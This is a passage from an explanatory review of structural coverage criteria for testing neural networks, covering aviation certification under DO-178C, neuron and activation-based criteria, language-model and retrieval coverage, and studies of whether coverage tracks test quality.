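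Measured coverage also depends on how a programmer writes the code. With a separate if-statement for each neuron, the two-neuron network would have four branch outcomes, and (1, 0) would cover only two of them. Adding (0, 1) would cover the rest, and the network with the wrong weight would pass both tests. If the program used a version of "max" without branches, any single input would give full coverage. Rajan and colleagues found that MC/DC similarly depended on coding style when they measured it on avionics software.

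### Counting on/off patterns

A stricter tester could require a test for every activation pattern, meaning every combination of neurons that are on or off. A neuron is on when its total is positive. A network with n neurons has up to 2^n patterns, or about 10^30 for 100 neurons. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 40 trillion years.

Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) argue in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* that the exponential growth in activation patterns makes MC/DC intractable for ReLU networks. They add that MC/DC is trivial for networks with a smooth activation function, which have no branches and need only one test. The intractability claim overstates what MC/DC requires. MC/DC treats each decision separately, so n if-statements with one condition each have only 2n outcomes to cover. Finding an input that switches on a particular neuron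 may still be hard, but the exponential growth applies only to a criterion that requires covering whole activation patterns.

Many patterns can never occur. In the correct two-neuron network, the two neurons cannot both be on, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 cannot both be positive. Both are off only when the readings are equal. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) excludes patterns that occur only on such boundaries, so by its definition the network has two realizable patterns out of four.

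Larger networks can also have far fewer than 2^n activation patterns. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) show that before training, the number of patterns is on average at most the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. Their experiments suggest that this bound also describes networks during training. For 100 neurons and two inputs, the bound is 10,000. But a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels gives a network 49,152 inputs, so the bound for 100 neurons is 100^49,152, far more than the 2^100 possible combinations.

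A tester could test only the patterns that are likely to occur. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) describes a way to find them for a given distribution of inputs. The method goes through the network layer by layer, identifies the neurons whose state is hardest to predict, and considers only the patterns that those neurons produce. This shortens the list but drops rare patterns, and rare situations may be the ones that a safety test most needs to include. If a pattern never appears in testing, the tester also has to work out whether any input could produce it.

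A test suite can exercise every realizable pattern and still miss a serious fault. The table compares the correct outputs with those of two faulty networks. The first has the single wrong weight described above, and the second also has a wrong weight in the other neuron, so that h2 = max(0, x2 − 0.5·x1).

| Input | Correct output | One wrong weight | Two wrong weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
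| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (1, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |

Counting patterns would help with the first faulty network, because both of its neurons are off over a range of inputs, including (1, 0.8), and any test from that range reveals the fault. The second faulty network has only two realizable patterns, like the correct one. The tests (1, 0) and (0, 1) exercise both patterns and pass, yet the output is wrong for almost every other pair of readings.

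An activation pattern only determines which linear formula the network applies. Around (1, 0), the faulty network computes x1 − 2·x2 instead of x1 − x2. The two formulas agree when x2 is zero, so a test at (1, 0), which checks the formula only at that point, misses the fault. Researchers have since designed criteria that use the activations in other ways, but the lack of a link between neurons and requirements is a problem for any such criterion too.

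### Weights do not trace to requirements

If tests never execute a line of ordinary code, an engineer can ask what the line is for and compare it with the requirements, as with the service mode in the speed limiter.

Suppose no test activates a certain neuron in a network that recognizes pedestrians. No requirement mentions that neuron, and an engineer who reads its weights usually cannot tell whether it responds to an unusual and dangerous scene that the tests omit or does nothing useful.

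Whether a weight is correct depends on the rest of the network. If the first neuron computed max(0, 2·x1 − 2·x2) and the program halved its activation before adding it to h2, the output would be correct for every input, even though the same weight of −2 was a fault in the earlier network.

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a joint statement of concerns with EUROCAE, reviews whether existing aviation standards suit systems that use machine learning. Slides from the committee behind the statement, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), explain that existing standards assume that people design software for other people to inspect, and that source code is traceable to functional requirements. But training produces a detailed design that people cannot directly understand or trace to what the system needs to do.

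Cofer (2023) applies this point to code in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Line 5 of the two-neuron program traces to a general instruction to multiply and add, but the same line could be used in a network that measures a difference, recognizes a pedestrian or steers an aircraft. Running it therefore provides no evidence about any of these functions.

One response is to find out what the neurons represent. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues proposed linking individual neurons to features of the input, to replace the link between requirements and code, but they only partly managed this in their own case study. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, object that developers cannot enforce the meaning of a neuron and can only investigate it after training. They therefore doubt that criteria based on a network's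 internal structure will bring much direct benefit. Their objection would be weaker if there were a reliable way to determine what each neuron does.

Without traceability, coverage also loses one of its main purposes in DO-178C, which is to help reveal unintended functions. An unintended behaviour in a network has no code of its own, unlike an extra function in handwritten software.

The 2017 case study by Cheng and colleagues illustrates this with networks that suggested how a car should move on a highway. The networks differed in size but learned from the same data. They were not supposed to suggest moving left at speed if another vehicle was on the car's left. The researchers used a solver to calculate the highest leftward speed each network could suggest in that situation. For the five networks where the solver found an answer, this speed ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second. One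 program that reads layer sizes and weights from a file could run all five, with full code coverage each time.

The solver took 5 seconds on the smallest of the five networks and 3.7 hours on the largest. It ran out of time on a sixth, even larger network, but proved in about three hours that the speed could never exceed 3 metres per second.

Cofer describes researchers who used a similar kind of tool to analyse an aircraft collision avoidance network. They confirmed that the network always turned the aircraft away from a dangerously close one flying in the same direction. They also found that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, and no line of code corresponded to this failure.

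### Meeting DO-178C at level D

DO-178C sets no structural coverage objective at level D, where a failure would have only minor effects. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel argue that a network can therefore meet all the level D objectives under the existing rules, as long as it stops learning before it enters service.

Dmitriev and colleagues base their argument on the distinction between high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do, and the more detailed low-level requirements. They treat the written description of the network's task as the high-level requirements and the trained network, including its weights, as the low-level ones. They take this idea from DO-331, the DO-178C supplement on model-based development. The objectives for low-level requirements do not apply at level D, so developers do not have to trace the weights or show that the tests cover them. They still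 have to test the software against every high-level requirement, with both normal and abnormal inputs.

They also considered treating the weights as a parameter file, like a table of settings. DO-178C would then require verification of all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which they judge impossible for a large network.

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel applied the argument to a hypothetical system that reads airport signs from a camera image and announces them to the pilot. They made 500 images with a flight simulator, kept 30% of them for testing, and added about 50 real images from cockpit videos. They sorted the test images into folders named after the requirements, and reviewers confirmed that each requirement had a test. The network had to detect at least 95% of the signs, and it detected more than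 99% in the combined test images.

Earlier versions of the network had done worse. The researchers reviewed the failures and found that the most common causes were too few training images of a particular condition and errors in the simulated data that put the labelled outline of a sign in the wrong place. Structural coverage would have revealed neither problem, because every line of code runs regardless of what the training data contained.

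The 50 real images were meant to demonstrate the method and are weak evidence about performance on a real airfield. Even if the network made no mistakes on 50 independent images, a tester could be 95% confident only that its error rate was below about 6%, which is not quite enough to confirm the 95% requirement.

At least one regulator has accepted a network at level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, agreed on how to show compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice. But level D requires little evidence about how software works. Cofer says it treats the software as a black box and has no objective that concerns unintended functions.

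### Two networks at level C

Level C adds objectives for low-level requirements and statement coverage. Statement coverage of a network is easy to achieve, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider it unrepresentative. The harder objectives are to trace the weights to high-level requirements and to show that tests cover everything the weights specify. The stricter coverage criteria at levels B and A are also easy to meet without testing the weights.

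*Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) proposed compensating through the design of the whole system. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues then built a level C version of the sign reader (*Runway Sign Classifier*, 2023), intended to warn the crew or brake automatically in a dangerous situation. It runs two networks with different structures, developed by different people in different programming languages and trained on images from different flight simulators. A separate monitor compares their answers and blocks the output if they disagree about the type or position of a sign. The researchers argue that, with this protection, each network needs to meet only level D, although the system as a whole is at level C.

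Of the 23 additional objectives analysed, 14 were met directly and 4 were covered by testing the trained networks instead of the final code. The other 5 were justified by the two-network design. Statement coverage, one of these 5, was not measured.

The design relies on the assumption that the two networks will seldom make the same mistake, rather than on evidence about each network. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason for caution, because separately written programs tended to fail together. Both sign-reading networks were also trained on data that followed the same list of requirements. The list includes dawn and dusk but not night, so both networks may be unable to read signs in the dark. If both miss a sign, they agree, and the monitor does not intervene.

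Dmitriev and colleagues measured the overlap between the networks' outlines of the signs by dividing the area both outlines covered by the total area either covered. The average was 0.66. They set the monitor to block results below 0.32, which kept the system available more than 95% of the time. At that threshold, two outlines of equal size can count as matching even if they share slightly less than half their area. These figures describe how often the networks agree, but the safety argument also depends on how often they agree on a wrong answer, which the study does not report.

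Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the European regulator, EASA, does not allow a lower assurance level merely because a network is one part of a larger system. A developer using this design would therefore have to convince EASA that the second network and the monitor limit the effect of a mistake.

### Testing the code around the network

Coverage keeps its usual meaning for the handwritten software that prepares the inputs, runs the network and uses its output. Suppose the two-sensor program also had a branch that replaced a missing reading with the last valid one. Ordinary inputs would not trigger this branch, but an engineer could trace it to a requirement and write a test for it. Dupuy and Leveson found faults in this kind of error-handling code in their satellite study.

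The loop that runs the network can also contain mistakes. Cheng and colleagues give the example of code that reads beyond the end of an array, which structural testing can help expose. Such a fault can corrupt the output even if every weight is correct. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore apply DO-178C unchanged to the conventional parts of a system.

Full coverage of this code still does not show that the aircraft runs the network the developers trained. Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and convert it for a smaller one on board. If the conversion rounded the weight −0.5 to −1, every line would run as before but the outputs would change. Dmitriev and colleagues point to back-to-back testing as a way to detect such differences. The tester gives the trained network and the on-board program the same inputs and compares their outputs. A mismatch reveals an error in the conversion,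 but if the trained network is wrong, both versions can give the same wrong answer.

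## How do coverage criteria for neural networks work?

Coverage criteria for neural networks take their list of requirements from the network's activations instead of its code. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, give a general definition that fits most of them. The tester divides the network into units, such as single neurons or pairs of neurons, and chooses a rule for scoring each unit from the activations that the tests produce. Then

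coverage = sum of the units' scores ÷ number of units.

In the simplest criteria, a unit scores 1 if at least one test puts it into a required state, and 0 otherwise. Researchers proposed most of the well-known criteria between 2017 and 2022, mainly for networks that classify images, and have since adapted some of them to language models.

### Neuron coverage

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced neuron coverage. On most of the systems they tested, a single input that ran all the code activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, so they counted neurons instead of statements:

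neuron coverage = neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold t on at least one test ÷ all neurons.

In the two-neuron network from the previous section, h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1). With a threshold of 0, the input (1, 0) activates only h1, so neuron coverage is 50%. Adding the input (0, 1) activates h2 and raises coverage to 100%.

The neuron coverage formula printed in the *DeepXplore* paper counts a neuron as covered only if it is active on all tests, but the text means at least one test. For example, if two tests are run on a network with two neurons, and neither neuron is active on both tests, the printed formula gives a coverage of zero. Later papers use "at least one".

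Neuron coverage is analogous to statement coverage. A neuron whose activation is zero has no influence on the next layer, much as a statement that doesn't run has no effect on the result. But an activation can be any number, so the tester has to choose a threshold it must exceed for the neuron to count as covered. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports that the standard test images for an image classifier called ResNet20 gave 99.16% neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.5 and 13.99% with a threshold of 0.75.

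With a fixed threshold, coverage also depends on the scale of the weights. In the two-neuron network, the input (0.5, 0) gives h1 an activation of 0.5, which is below a threshold of 0.75. If a programmer doubled both of h1's weights and halved its activation before the final addition, the network would compute the same function, but the same input would give h1 an activation of 1 and cover it.

The tester must also decide what counts as a neuron. Many image networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, which produces thousands of activations. Testers commonly treat each set of weights as one neuron and combine its activations into a single value. By this count, LeNet-1, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, has only 52 neurons.

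Pei and colleagues also used neuron coverage to generate tests. Their method takes several networks trained for the same task and an image that they all assign to the same class c. It picks one network at random, along with a neuron that no test has yet activated, and changes the image in small steps to increase

(the other networks' scores for c) − λ1 × (the chosen network's score for c) + λ2 × (the neuron's activation).

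The first two terms increase disagreement between the networks, and the third increases coverage. The tester sets λ1 and λ2 to balance these aims, and also chooses the step size and the activation threshold. Each step follows the gradient, the direction of change that raises the total fastest. The method keeps the images realistic by restricting the changes, for example to making the whole image lighter or darker.

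When the networks disagree, at least one of them is probably wrong, so the tester doesn't need a label to find a likely fault. In one case, a steering network turned left at a bend, but when the image was slightly darker, it turned right, into the guardrail. Because the networks are checked only against each other, this approach cannot reveal a mistake that they all share.

### Ranges of activation

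Neuron coverage treats an activation just above the threshold the same as one a hundred times larger. In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) proposed criteria that distinguish them. They first run the network on its training data and record each neuron's lowest and highest activation. They treat the range between these values as the neuron's main behaviour and anything outside it as a corner case, by analogy with the normal and unusual behaviour of ordinary programs.

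Multisection coverage divides each neuron's range into k equal sections:

multisection coverage = sections that at least one test reaches ÷ (k × number of neurons).

Suppose both neurons in the two-neuron network had activations between 0 and 1 during training, and k is 4. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give each neuron one activation of 1 and one of 0, so they reach the top and bottom sections of both neurons. That covers 4 of the 8 sections, or 50%. Four more inputs, (0.4, 0), (0.6, 0), (0, 0.4) and (0, 0.6), reach the remaining sections. All six inputs contain a zero, so the faulty network described earlier, with −2 in place of −1, would pass every test at 100% multisection coverage.

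Boundary coverage counts the corner cases:

boundary coverage = (neurons pushed above their range + neurons pushed below it) ÷ (2 × number of neurons).

Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper side, so it is the fraction of neurons pushed above their range. The input (3, 0) gives h1 an activation of 3, which is above its range. Boundary coverage is then 1 of 4 and strong activation coverage is 1 of 2. Multisection coverage doesn't change, because 3 lies outside every section.

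This example also shows that some requirements may be impossible or pointless to meet. A ReLU neuron never outputs less than zero, so no input can push either neuron below its range, and boundary coverage of this network cannot exceed 50%. Reaching even 50% would require two inputs that the network was not meant to handle, because the sensors report values from 0 to 1 and a reading of 3 could only come from a fault.

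For ordinary test data, strong activation coverage may mostly reflect the sizes of the data sets. If training and test images come from the same source, a neuron's highest activation is equally likely to occur on any image. Ma and colleagues used digit data with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so the chance that the highest activation occurs on a test image is 10,000 ÷ 70,000, or 14.3%. They measured coverage of 13.5% and 14.9% on two of their three digit networks, but 38.5% on the smallest.

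Coverage also depends on the settings. On LeNet-5, a larger digit network, the 10,000 test images reached 68.5% multisection coverage with 1,000 sections per neuron and 37.2% with 10,000. Each test reaches at most one section of each neuron, so full coverage needs at least as many tests as there are sections per neuron. For the same reason, as *DeepGini* (2019) points out, almost all single tests have the same multisection coverage, so the measure cannot show which of two tests is more useful. When Ma and colleagues widened each neuron's range by one standard deviation of its activation, boundary coverage for LeNet-1 fell from 43.3% to 8.7%.

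Top-k coverage is the fraction of neurons that were among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. It needs neither the threshold nor the ranges. With k = 1, the input (1, 0) covers h1 and (0, 1) covers h2. With k = 2, any input covers both, because the layer has only two neurons.

Raising k cannot lower top-k coverage under this definition. Usman and colleagues report 88.57% for LeNet-1 with k = 10 but 1% with k = 1,000, so their tool must handle large values of k differently.

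Ma and colleagues also count top-k patterns, the distinct combinations of most active neurons across all the layers. For large networks, this count measures little more than the number of tests. On the VGG-19 network, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 patterns.

### Neurons as conditions and decisions

Apart from top-k patterns, the criteria above are defined on individual neurons. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts MC/DC to also test how neurons in one layer affect those in the next. It treats each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. A change in the sign of a neuron's total before ReLU, with zero counted as positive, corresponds to a switch between true and false.

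Sign-sign coverage, the form closest to MC/DC, is the share of all pairs of a condition neuron and a decision neuron that the tests cover. Two tests cover a pair if, from one test to the other, both neurons in the pair change sign and no other neuron in the condition neuron's layer does.

The paper's own example has three condition neurons. The table shows the totals before ReLU for two inputs.

| Input | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Decision |
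|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 |

Only condition 1 changes sign, and so does the decision, so these inputs cover that pair. Sun and colleagues describe such coverage as evidence that the condition's sign change independently affects the decision, but their example doesn't support this. The decision's total is

2 × activation 1 − 7 × activation 2 + activation 3.

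If condition 1 alone had switched off, the total would have dropped from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as positive. The total became negative because the activation of condition 2 rose from 0 to 2. The criterion allows this rise because the sign stayed the same. In ordinary MC/DC, conditions are either true or false, so the unchanged conditions cannot cause the new outcome.

Three variants replace one or both of the sign changes with a large change in value:

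| Variant | Condition neuron | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Changes sign | Changes sign |
| Value-sign | Keeps its sign, large change in value | Changes sign |
| Sign-value | Changes sign | Keeps its sign, large change in value |
| Value-value | Keeps its sign, large change in value | Keeps its sign, large change in value |

In all four criteria, the other neurons in the condition's layer keep their signs. The tester decides what counts as a large change. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the decision's total to at least double for sign-value coverage and to grow at least fivefold for value-value coverage, but set no minimum for the change in the condition.

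Sign-sign coverage subsumes neuron coverage with a threshold of zero, because a decision neuron that changes sign must be positive in one of the two tests. Covering every activation pattern would be even stronger, but it is impractical for the reasons given in the previous section.

Random inputs seldom meet these requirements, so Sun and colleagues search for suitable pairs. They start from an existing image and record which neurons are positive. With the signs fixed, linear equations describe the network exactly. They then require the chosen condition and decision to change sign and the other conditions to keep theirs, and use a linear programming solver to search for the image closest to the original that meets these constraints. The closeness of the images also provides a test oracle, because two nearly identical images should get the same label.

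A later version of the paper, *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, explains that the solver cannot handle very large networks or those with smooth activation functions, so the researchers use a gradient search for these. The search moves the second image closer to the first if too many other neurons have changed sign, and further away if the required changes have not yet happened. It works on larger networks but can fail to find a pair even when one exists.

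On ten small digit-recognition networks, the tests generated with the solver reached between 86.7% and 100% sign-sign coverage. Usman and colleagues measured only 5.77% sign-sign coverage for the 10,000 standard test images on LeNet-1, although the same images reached 100% value-value coverage. Their figures are not directly comparable with those for the ten networks because they applied the criteria to groups of neurons to keep the calculation manageable.

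### Distance from the training data

A different approach compares the activations a test input produces with those the network produced on its training data. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) argue in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* that a network is more likely to make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, so a test set should range from inputs that resemble the training data to inputs that differ from it considerably. They call this difference surprise and measure it using an input's activation trace, the list of activations it produces.

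Distance-based surprise applies to networks that sort inputs into classes. It takes three steps:

1. Find the training input of the same predicted class whose trace is nearest to the test's trace, and call the distance a.
2. From that training input, find the nearest trace of any other class, and call the distance b.
3. Divide a by b.

Suppose the two-neuron network is trained to identify which sensor reads higher, using only the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their traces are also (1, 0) and (0, 1), so b = √2, or about 1.41. The test (0.4, 0) has the trace (0.4, 0), which is 0.6 from the nearest training trace of its class, so its surprise is 0.6 ÷ 1.41 = 0.42. The test (3, 0) is at a distance of 2, so its surprise is 1.41.

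To turn these values into coverage, the tester chooses an upper bound U, divides the range from 0 to U into equal buckets, and calculates

surprise coverage = buckets that contain at least one test ÷ all buckets.

With U = 2 and four buckets, the two tests fall into the first and third, so coverage is 50%.

The second measure, likelihood-based surprise, also works for networks that output a number, such as a steering angle. It estimates the density of training traces around the test's trace and takes the negative logarithm, so a test in a sparse region scores high.

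Kim, Feldt and Yoo acknowledge that the analogy with structural coverage is loose, since a program has a finite number of statements but there is no limit to how surprising an input can be. A picture of a traffic sign would surprise a network that classifies animals, but it is irrelevant to testing that network. The upper bound on surprise is meant to exclude such inputs, but the tester has to choose it. For likelihood-based surprise, they used bounds from 5 to 2,000 on their four networks, so the same coverage percentage can mean different things for different networks.

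The tester also chooses how many buckets to use and which layers to measure. Calculating likelihood-based surprise on all the neurons was infeasible, so Kim, Feldt and Yoo used one layer at a time and dropped neurons whose activation hardly varied. The choice of layer can greatly affect the results. In one experiment, they used surprise to detect one type of adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make the network get it wrong. Guessing would score 50%, and their detector scored 99.61% with one layer of a digit-recognition network and 37.96% with another.

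### Paths through the network

None of these measures identifies which neurons were responsible for the network's answer. To address this, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) proposed neuron path coverage in *NPC*. It adapts path coverage, which requires tests to follow different routes through a program. Every input passes through every layer of a network, so they instead define a path as the neurons that contributed most to the answer.

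The first step is layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score of the predicted class and works backwards, dividing that score among the neurons of each layer according to their contribution. The shares in each layer add up to the original score, and a neuron that counted against the prediction gets a negative share.

The path contains the most relevant neurons in each layer, added in descending order of relevance until their combined share exceeds a proportion α of the score. For example, suppose the score is 10, α is 0.8, and the shares in one layer are 5, 4, 2 and −1. The first two shares add up to 9, which is more than 8, so the path includes only those two neurons from that layer.

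A network may be trained on a million images, so Xie and colleagues group similar paths within each class. They merge each group into one typical path, keeping the neurons that appear in more than a proportion β of the group's paths.

The structure-based version of the criterion compares the path of each test with the typical paths of its predicted class. In each layer, it divides the number of neurons the two paths share by the number that appear in either. If the test's path contains neurons A, B and C, and the typical path contains B, C and D, the similarity is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The tester divides the scale from 0 to 1 into m buckets and calculates

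path coverage = buckets reached ÷ (classes × groups per class × layers × m).

The activation-based version instead finds the most similar training input in each group and measures how far the test input's activations are from that input's activations along the typical path. It divides these distances into buckets up to a chosen limit. Xie and colleagues compare the first version to a program's control flow, which is the order in which its statements run, and the activation-based version to its data flow, which is the values that pass between statements.

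Full structure-based coverage is often impossible. In a layer of ten neurons, the similarity is a fraction with a denominator of at most ten, so it can take at most 32 different values above zero. Xie and colleagues used 200 buckets, so tests could fill at most 16% of them for such a layer.

This criterion comes with a way to choose some of its settings. Xie and colleagues set the activations on an input's path to zero and checked whether the network's answer changed, then did the same with all the other neurons. On one image classifier with α = 0.9, the paths contained 17.9% of the neurons on average. Switching off these neurons changed every answer, while switching off the rest changed 0.1% of them. This supports the claim that the paths matter to the answer, but it doesn't show that a test with an unusual path is more likely to reveal a fault.

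### Settings and costs

Running the tests takes the same time under every criterion. The table shows what each one needs in addition.

| Criterion | Counterpart in code | Settings | Additional cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Statement coverage | Threshold | One mark per neuron |
| Multisection | Normal behaviour | Number of sections | A run over the training data, k marks per neuron |
| Boundary, strong activation | Corner cases | Margin around the range | A run over the training data, one or two marks per neuron |
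| Top-k | Main functions | k | Ranking the neurons in each layer for every test |
| MC/DC-style | MC/DC | Size of a large change, single neurons or groups | Comparing pairs of tests for every pair of neurons |
| Surprise | None close | Layers, buckets, upper bound | Comparing every test with the training data |
| Path | Path coverage, data flow | α, β, groups, buckets, upper bound | Relevance calculation for every training input and test |

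For a network with 94,059 neurons, such as the version of ResNet-50 that Ma and colleagues tested, multisection coverage with 1,000 sections per neuron has to track about 94 million sections. The MC/DC-style criteria require a lot of computation for a different reason. They compare pairs of tests, and 10,000 tests form about 50 million pairs.

### Language models

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). Each transformer block has an attention module, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward module, which then processes each token separately. Ren and colleagues adapted the earlier criteria to this design and applied them to models including BERT, T5 and Llama-2.

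They count the outputs of the attention and feed-forward modules as neurons, along with the feed-forward module's intermediate activations. They leave out the values used only to compute each token's attention weight. Each neuron has a separate activation for every token, so they average these over the text before applying a criterion.

Averaging a neuron's activation over all tokens reduces computation, but it can hide a strong response to a single token. If the activation is 5 on one token and 0 on the other 99, the average is 0.05. Even a threshold of 0.25 would leave the neuron uncovered, although that one token may have determined the model's answer.

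Ren and colleagues had to exclude several criteria because they required too much computation. One earlier proposal requires tests for every on/off combination of small groups of neurons within a layer. A layer of 4,000 neurons has about 8 million pairs and 10.7 billion groups of three, and each group of three has eight combinations. Ren and colleagues excluded top-k and sign-sign coverage because these need more computation than most of the other criteria. They also left out neuron path coverage, because its relevance calculation works only for models that choose between fixed answers, not for models that generate text.

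They tested the remaining criteria on classification tasks with sets of 5,000 texts. On Llama-2, neuron coverage fell from 96.6% at a threshold of 0.25 to 60.3% at 0.5 and 37.1% at 0.75. Multisection coverage fell from 98.9% with 10 sections to 87.5% with 100.

Strong activation coverage was 45.1%, which is higher than expected. The smallest training set for these tasks had 25,000 texts, so by the calculation used for the digit images, coverage should be at most 5,000 ÷ 30,000, or 17%. The difference may arise because the test texts differ from the training texts, or because the ranges come from only part of the training data.

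Ren and colleagues also included a newer criterion, causality-aware coverage, which measures links between neurons in neighbouring layers. For each link, a statistical test checks whether the two neurons' activations on the test inputs still depend on each other after adjustment for the influence of other neurons. Coverage is the share of links that show this dependence. Ren and colleagues used only three layers to limit the amount of computation. On Llama-2, the original texts covered only 1.7% of the links.

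### Retrieval systems

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up relevant documents and adds them to a language model's input before the model responds. Developers first divide the documents into short passages, or chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk and each question into a list of numbers, and the system retrieves the k chunks whose numbers are most similar to those of the question.

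Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, proposed a criterion for the retrieval step:

chunk coverage = chunks retrieved for at least one test question ÷ all chunks.

In one example, every test question retrieves the same three chunks from a collection of 100. The answers may all be correct, but chunk coverage is only 3%. With three chunks per question, full coverage would take at least 34 questions.

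This criterion is also modelled on code coverage, and calculating it requires only a record of what the system retrieved. The result depends on how the developers divide the documents, which embedding model they use and how many chunks the system retrieves per question. Developers can raise coverage by having a second language model write questions about chunks that no test has retrieved. In experiments with medical records and financial documents, coverage-guided testing reached half of the attainable coverage 1.7 times as fast as random selection.

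Chunk coverage avoids one problem of the neuron-based criteria, because an engineer can read an uncovered chunk and decide whether it matters. The tests need a question about a chunk that contains the maximum dose of a drug, but not about one that contains only a page footer. As with code, a tester still needs an oracle to judge whether the system retrieved the right chunk and whether the language model used it correctly.

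## Do neural coverage criteria measure how good a test set is?

A coverage figure helps to judge a test set only if weak sets score low and better ones score higher. It matters whether structural criteria have this property, because Usman and colleagues think they are likely candidates for use in certifying safety-critical systems that contain neural networks. The first doubts were about neuron coverage, because so few tests were needed to reach almost 100%.

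### Almost full coverage from 25 images

Sun and colleagues trained ten networks to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images. Each network was at least 97% accurate. For each one, they picked 25 test images at random and measured neuron coverage of almost 100%, but the tests produced no adversarial examples. Finding none is unsurprising, since a network that is wrong on 3% of images has a 47% chance of making no mistake on 25 of them. But a developer who tested only until neuron coverage was full would have stopped after about 25 images.

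Sun and colleagues, however, had altered the test images to raise coverage as far as possible. Most of an MNIST image is background, where the pixels have the value 0. They replaced these zeros with random values between 0 and 0.1. Their networks had 784 input pixels, at most 500 neurons in the layers between input and output, and 10 output neurons. If the coverage count included the pixels, a single altered image would have covered more than 60% of the total.

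Later accounts leave out this step. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes the tests as 25 randomly selected images from the MNIST test set, and *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) as 25 random test inputs. Sun and colleagues add to the confusion in their introduction by attributing 100% coverage to a few images from the training set.

Unaltered images can give much lower figures. When Pei and colleagues ran all 10,000 MNIST test images on three other digit networks, they measured neuron coverage of 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%, though the complete test set for their malware detectors reached 100%. Ren and colleagues' figures for Llama-2 showed that coverage also depends heavily on the activation threshold. With a low threshold, a better test set may have almost no room to score higher. A high threshold leaves room, but a tester still needs evidence that covering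 the remaining neurons would expose more faults.

The 25-image experiment therefore shows that neuron coverage can be a very weak rule for deciding when to stop testing, at least for small networks and low thresholds. It does not show whether stricter criteria are better, or whether coverage is informative before it reaches its maximum.

### Coverage and robustness across 100 networks

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compares eight coverage measures with two estimates of a network's robustness. A network is robust if small changes to an input do not alter its answer. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input, and the CLEVER score estimates how large a change the network can withstand before its answer changes.

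They trained 14 networks on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then attacked each network with three methods of making adversarial examples and retrained it separately on the examples from each method, which gave 75 more networks. The experiment took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score (Kendall's τ between −0.16 and −0.29) and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. On CIFAR-10, multisection coverage, top-k coverage and likelihood-based surprise also correlated negatively with the CLEVER score. The only positive correlation was a weak one for strong activation coverage on CIFAR-10.

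These correlations are limited evidence about test sets, because Dong and colleagues varied the networks but ran the same standard test images on every network trained for a given task. The equivalent for ordinary software would be to run one set of tests on 100 versions of a program and check whether the versions with higher statement coverage had fewer bugs. Even if they didn't, coverage could still be useful for comparing two test sets on the same version.

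In a second analysis that addresses the question more directly, Dong and colleagues added the adversarial examples to both the training and the test data, then compared the increase in coverage with the change in robustness after retraining. They found no correlation for any criterion except top-k coverage, which correlated negatively with the CLEVER robustness score on CIFAR-10.

Retraining complicates the interpretation because it can change every weight, whereas fixing a bug in a program usually leaves the rest of the code the same. Dong and colleagues point out that the retrained network may be very different from the original. A test set could therefore be good at revealing weaknesses even if retraining on it failed to remove them. The correlations also depended on the type of network, and those for the GoogLeNet family were often opposite to those for other families.

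### Retraining on tests that raise coverage

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) checks directly whether coverage matters by comparing failing tests that increase it with failing tests that do not. The comparison is part of a replication of a 2020 study by Yan and colleagues. Both studies used DeepHunter, which alters images at random and uses coverage to guide the process. It can change an image's brightness, contrast or individual pixels, add noise, or shift, scale, shear, rotate or blur the image.

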